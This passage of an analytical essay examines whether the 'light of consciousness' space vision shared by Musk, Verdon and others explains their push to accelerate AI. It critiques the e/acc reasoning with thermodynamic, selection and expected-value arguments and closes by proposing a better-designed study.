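| Altman | a flourishing humanity | great promise and grave danger | runs OpenAI; has argued both for and against government approval |
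| Andreessen | 50 billion people and then many more | will save lives, so slowing it is deadly | invests in AI and pays to oppose strict rules |
| Verdon | consciousness and intelligence, in machines | almost no danger to life as a whole | makes AI chips and campaigns for speed |

The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also has interests in both space and AI, but he tied his 2025 takeover of the rocket maker Relativity Space to data centres in orbit. That business plan doesn't depend on any view about what should fill the universe. Tallinn's best-known argument is also a poor fit for the premise, because it is about keeping AI from killing people.

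The founders in the table agree on less than the critics suggest. All of them want something to spread beyond Earth, but only Musk and Verdon regularly describe it as consciousness, and only Musk emphasizes that it might exist nowhere else. Comparing Musk with Verdon, who uses almost the same words, is therefore the fairest test of Musk's premise.

### The accelerationists' argument

Truthdig quotes Verdon's statement that e/acc aims to "spread the light of consciousness to the stars", which differs by one word from Musk's slogan of March 2021. Verdon has also spoken of expanding the "scope and scale of civilization", where Musk speaks of the scope and scale of consciousness. Verdon probably borrowed both phrases from Musk. He and a colleague call the loss of consciousness in the universe "the absolute worst outcome", which expresses the aim of preserving consciousness as strongly as any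 of Musk's statements.

Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, explain why this concern leads them to favour speed. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Physics favours arrangements of matter that capture more usable energy and turn it into entropy, or disorder.
2. Life, intelligence and capitalism all emerged because they do this well.
3. Competition finds better ways to do it than any central authority could, because no authority can know enough about a complex society.
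4. Consciousness appears naturally once intelligence becomes sufficiently large and complex, and conscious minds outcompete unconscious ones.
5. The "light of consciousness/intelligence" can spread to the stars only if it moves from living bodies into machines.
6. So people should speed up AI and leave the market to guide it.

The first step comes from the physicist Jeremy England's theory of how matter driven by an outside energy source can organise itself to absorb more energy. Torres points out that the theory is speculative and that England doesn't extend it to economics. Even if the theory is correct, it doesn't show that people ought to help the process along. One reader of the post asked whether a doctor should let a patient die of cancer because her body would return nutrients to the soil.

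Thermodynamics also gives no one a reason to hurry, because its laws determine the direction of a process but not its speed. Entropy will increase whether people build AI this decade or in a thousand years.

For the third step, the post cites the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more among its members. This is a fair argument for letting companies try different designs, as long as failures are survivable. But if a thousand laboratories each ran an independent 0.1% risk of a disaster that killed everyone, the chance of at least one would be 63%. Torres reports that accelerationists expect a thousand good AIs to restrain a bad one. Whether they could depends on whether defence is easier than attack, and Fisher's theorem has no bearing on that.

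The fourth step matters most to anyone who cares about consciousness. According to the post, there is "no need to worry" about intelligent machines without experience, because evolution would put them at a disadvantage. That would rule out Bostrom's "Disneyland without children", but the only evidence in the post is the claim that consciousness comes with greater intelligence.

Selection could just as easily favor unconscious machines. Suppose they can do the same work with slightly fewer resources, and so multiply 1% faster in each round of copying. If the two kinds start in equal numbers, the unconscious machines will outnumber the conscious ones by about 21,000 to one after a thousand rounds. The ratio would be reversed if the conscious machines had the 1% advantage. Competition greatly magnifies even a small advantage, but nobody knows which kind of machine would have it.

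Bostrom also wants a universe full of valuable lives, but he puts safety before speed. Torres says that accelerationists and longtermists have a "family dispute" about how likely AGI is to kill everyone. Verdon puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero", and that low estimate is a large part of the disagreement.

But a low probability isn't enough to justify Verdon's conclusion. By Bostrom's arithmetic, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million should therefore still accept a year's delay that removes a hundredth of it. Verdon must believe either that the risk is almost inconceivably small or that slowing down wouldn't reduce it. He argues the second, saying that central control is bound to fail and that "stagnation is far more dangerous than growth".

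Verdon may also count fewer outcomes as catastrophes. Truthdig quotes him as aiming to "minimize existential risk to life itself, as a whole", and the 2022 post declares "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". If conscious machines replaced every human, he might consider the light of consciousness preserved. Larry Page took much the same view in his quarrel with Musk.

Verdon and Bostrom disagree about whether uncontrolled competition will produce a future worth having. Verdon trusts it to select for conscious and capable minds, while Bostrom thinks it might leave no minds at all, or only unfeeling ones. So both can want conscious life to spread through space and still disagree completely about whether to slow AI development.

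### A different case for speed

Andreessen seems to reject Verdon's theory of machine minds. In a June 2023 essay, he wrote that "AI will not destroy the world, and in fact may save it". He argued that AI is code that people build, own and control, and that it has no more wish to kill anyone than a toaster has. He and Verdon recommend the same policy, but Verdon welcomes AI as the next form of life, whereas Andreessen isn't afraid of it because he thinks it isn't alive.

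Andreessen's moral argument is also about people alive today or soon to be born. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* quotes his claim that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire, so that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". The paper describes this as a longtermist obligation, but Andreessen doesn't mention the distant future in this argument. His argument requires no view about space, and it is closer to the case for speed in Bostrom's 2026 paper, in which he considers only people who already exist.

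The accelerationist message also suits investors because it makes investment a moral duty. Mother Jones quotes a post by Beff Jezos calling charitable donations "a waste" and advising people to fund inspiring start-ups instead. Andreessen has described innovation in a market as "inherently philanthropic". The message's appeal to investors doesn't show that either man is insincere.

In *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, the cosmist writer Giulio Prisco welcomed the 2022 post. That supports Torres's view that e/acc belongs to an older family of ideas. It doesn't show that the family has a common policy on AI, since Yudkowsky's ideas belong to it too.

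### What the premise does and doesn't decide

Yudkowsky's career is more revealing than any comparison between founders. According to Truthdig, his institute's original mission was "to accelerate toward artificial intelligence". By the early 2000s he had come to see AI as a danger, and he later called for a ban. By Brennan's account, he still hopes that humanity's descendants will spread across the stars, so the most likely reason for his reversal is that he changed his mind about the risk. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, has similarly divided views, describing himself as an accelerationist about nearly everything except human-level AI.

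So the cosmic premise doesn't determine a person's position on AI. Torres could answer that the TESCREAL bundle predicts this disagreement, since its members share a goal but disagree about how dangerous AI is. But if one ideology can lead people either to race to build AI or to demand a ban on it, it can't by itself explain why someone chose to race.

The premise may still affect how strongly people act. If *V* is the value of a good long-term future and Δ*p* is the change a company makes to the chance of reaching it, the company's effect on that future is worth Δ*p* × *V*. A larger *V* makes the effect more important, but a company that lowers the chance still does harm.

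Suppose a founder believes that his company raises the chance of a good future by one in a million. If he counts only the eight billion people now alive, that is worth about 8,000 lives. If he counts the 10³⁰ people who could live over a billion years on Bostrom's smaller estimate, it is worth 10²⁴ lives, and almost any harm the company does today will look trivial by comparison. If the company instead lowers the chance by one in a million, the expected harm is as large as the benefit he hoped for.

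Founders nearly always believe their own companies will help, so in practice a larger *V* tends to strengthen their case for going ahead. *Whose Safety?* (2026) makes a similar point in discussing Gebru and Torres, noting that believers are still building AGI and that their fear of apocalypse "animates their quest to develop it first". *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, adds that talk of safety and benefiting humanity helps companies evade accountability.

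This weaker thesis fits Musk and Altman well. Both have called AI a threat to humanity's existence and gave that as a reason to found OpenAI. The cosmic premise strengthens their argument, but they didn't need it. The deaths of eight billion people would be reason enough to want a careful builder to win the race to develop AI, so a founder who feared only for people alive today could justify joining the race in the same way.

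This explanation fits Bezos and Andreessen less well. Neither presents his AI investments as a way to prevent the apocalypse, and the prospect of profit is enough to explain them.

### The limits of five cases

Yudkowsky and Verdon both have a cosmic vision but take different views of AI, so sharing the vision doesn't guarantee agreement. But five founders are too few to show that the vision has no influence. It could make a particular view of AI more likely without leading everyone to it, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though some smokers never develop it.

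If holding the premise raised the chance that a founder opposes strict AI rules from 40% to 60%, that would be a large effect. Yet a group of five founders would have about a 91% chance of including some on each side, whether all five held the premise or none did. A mixed group is therefore no evidence either way about an effect of that size.

These five are also famous partly because they have built or financed AI, so we shouldn't conclude from them that cosmic beliefs lead people to do so. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have spent tens of billions of dollars on AI without justifying it by the goal of settling the galaxy. All five are also wealthy men in the American technology industry, and their investments give them other reasons to want particular rules.

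A better study would start with a list of everyone who runs or funds a large AI developer, whether or not they have mentioned space. One group of researchers could classify what each person says about the long-term future, while a second group, without seeing those statements, recorded each person's decisions on safety and regulation. The researchers would then need to compare people with similar financial interests. It would also help to follow the same people over time, because a founder who changed his mind about space but not about AI would provide better evidence than more speeches on either subject.
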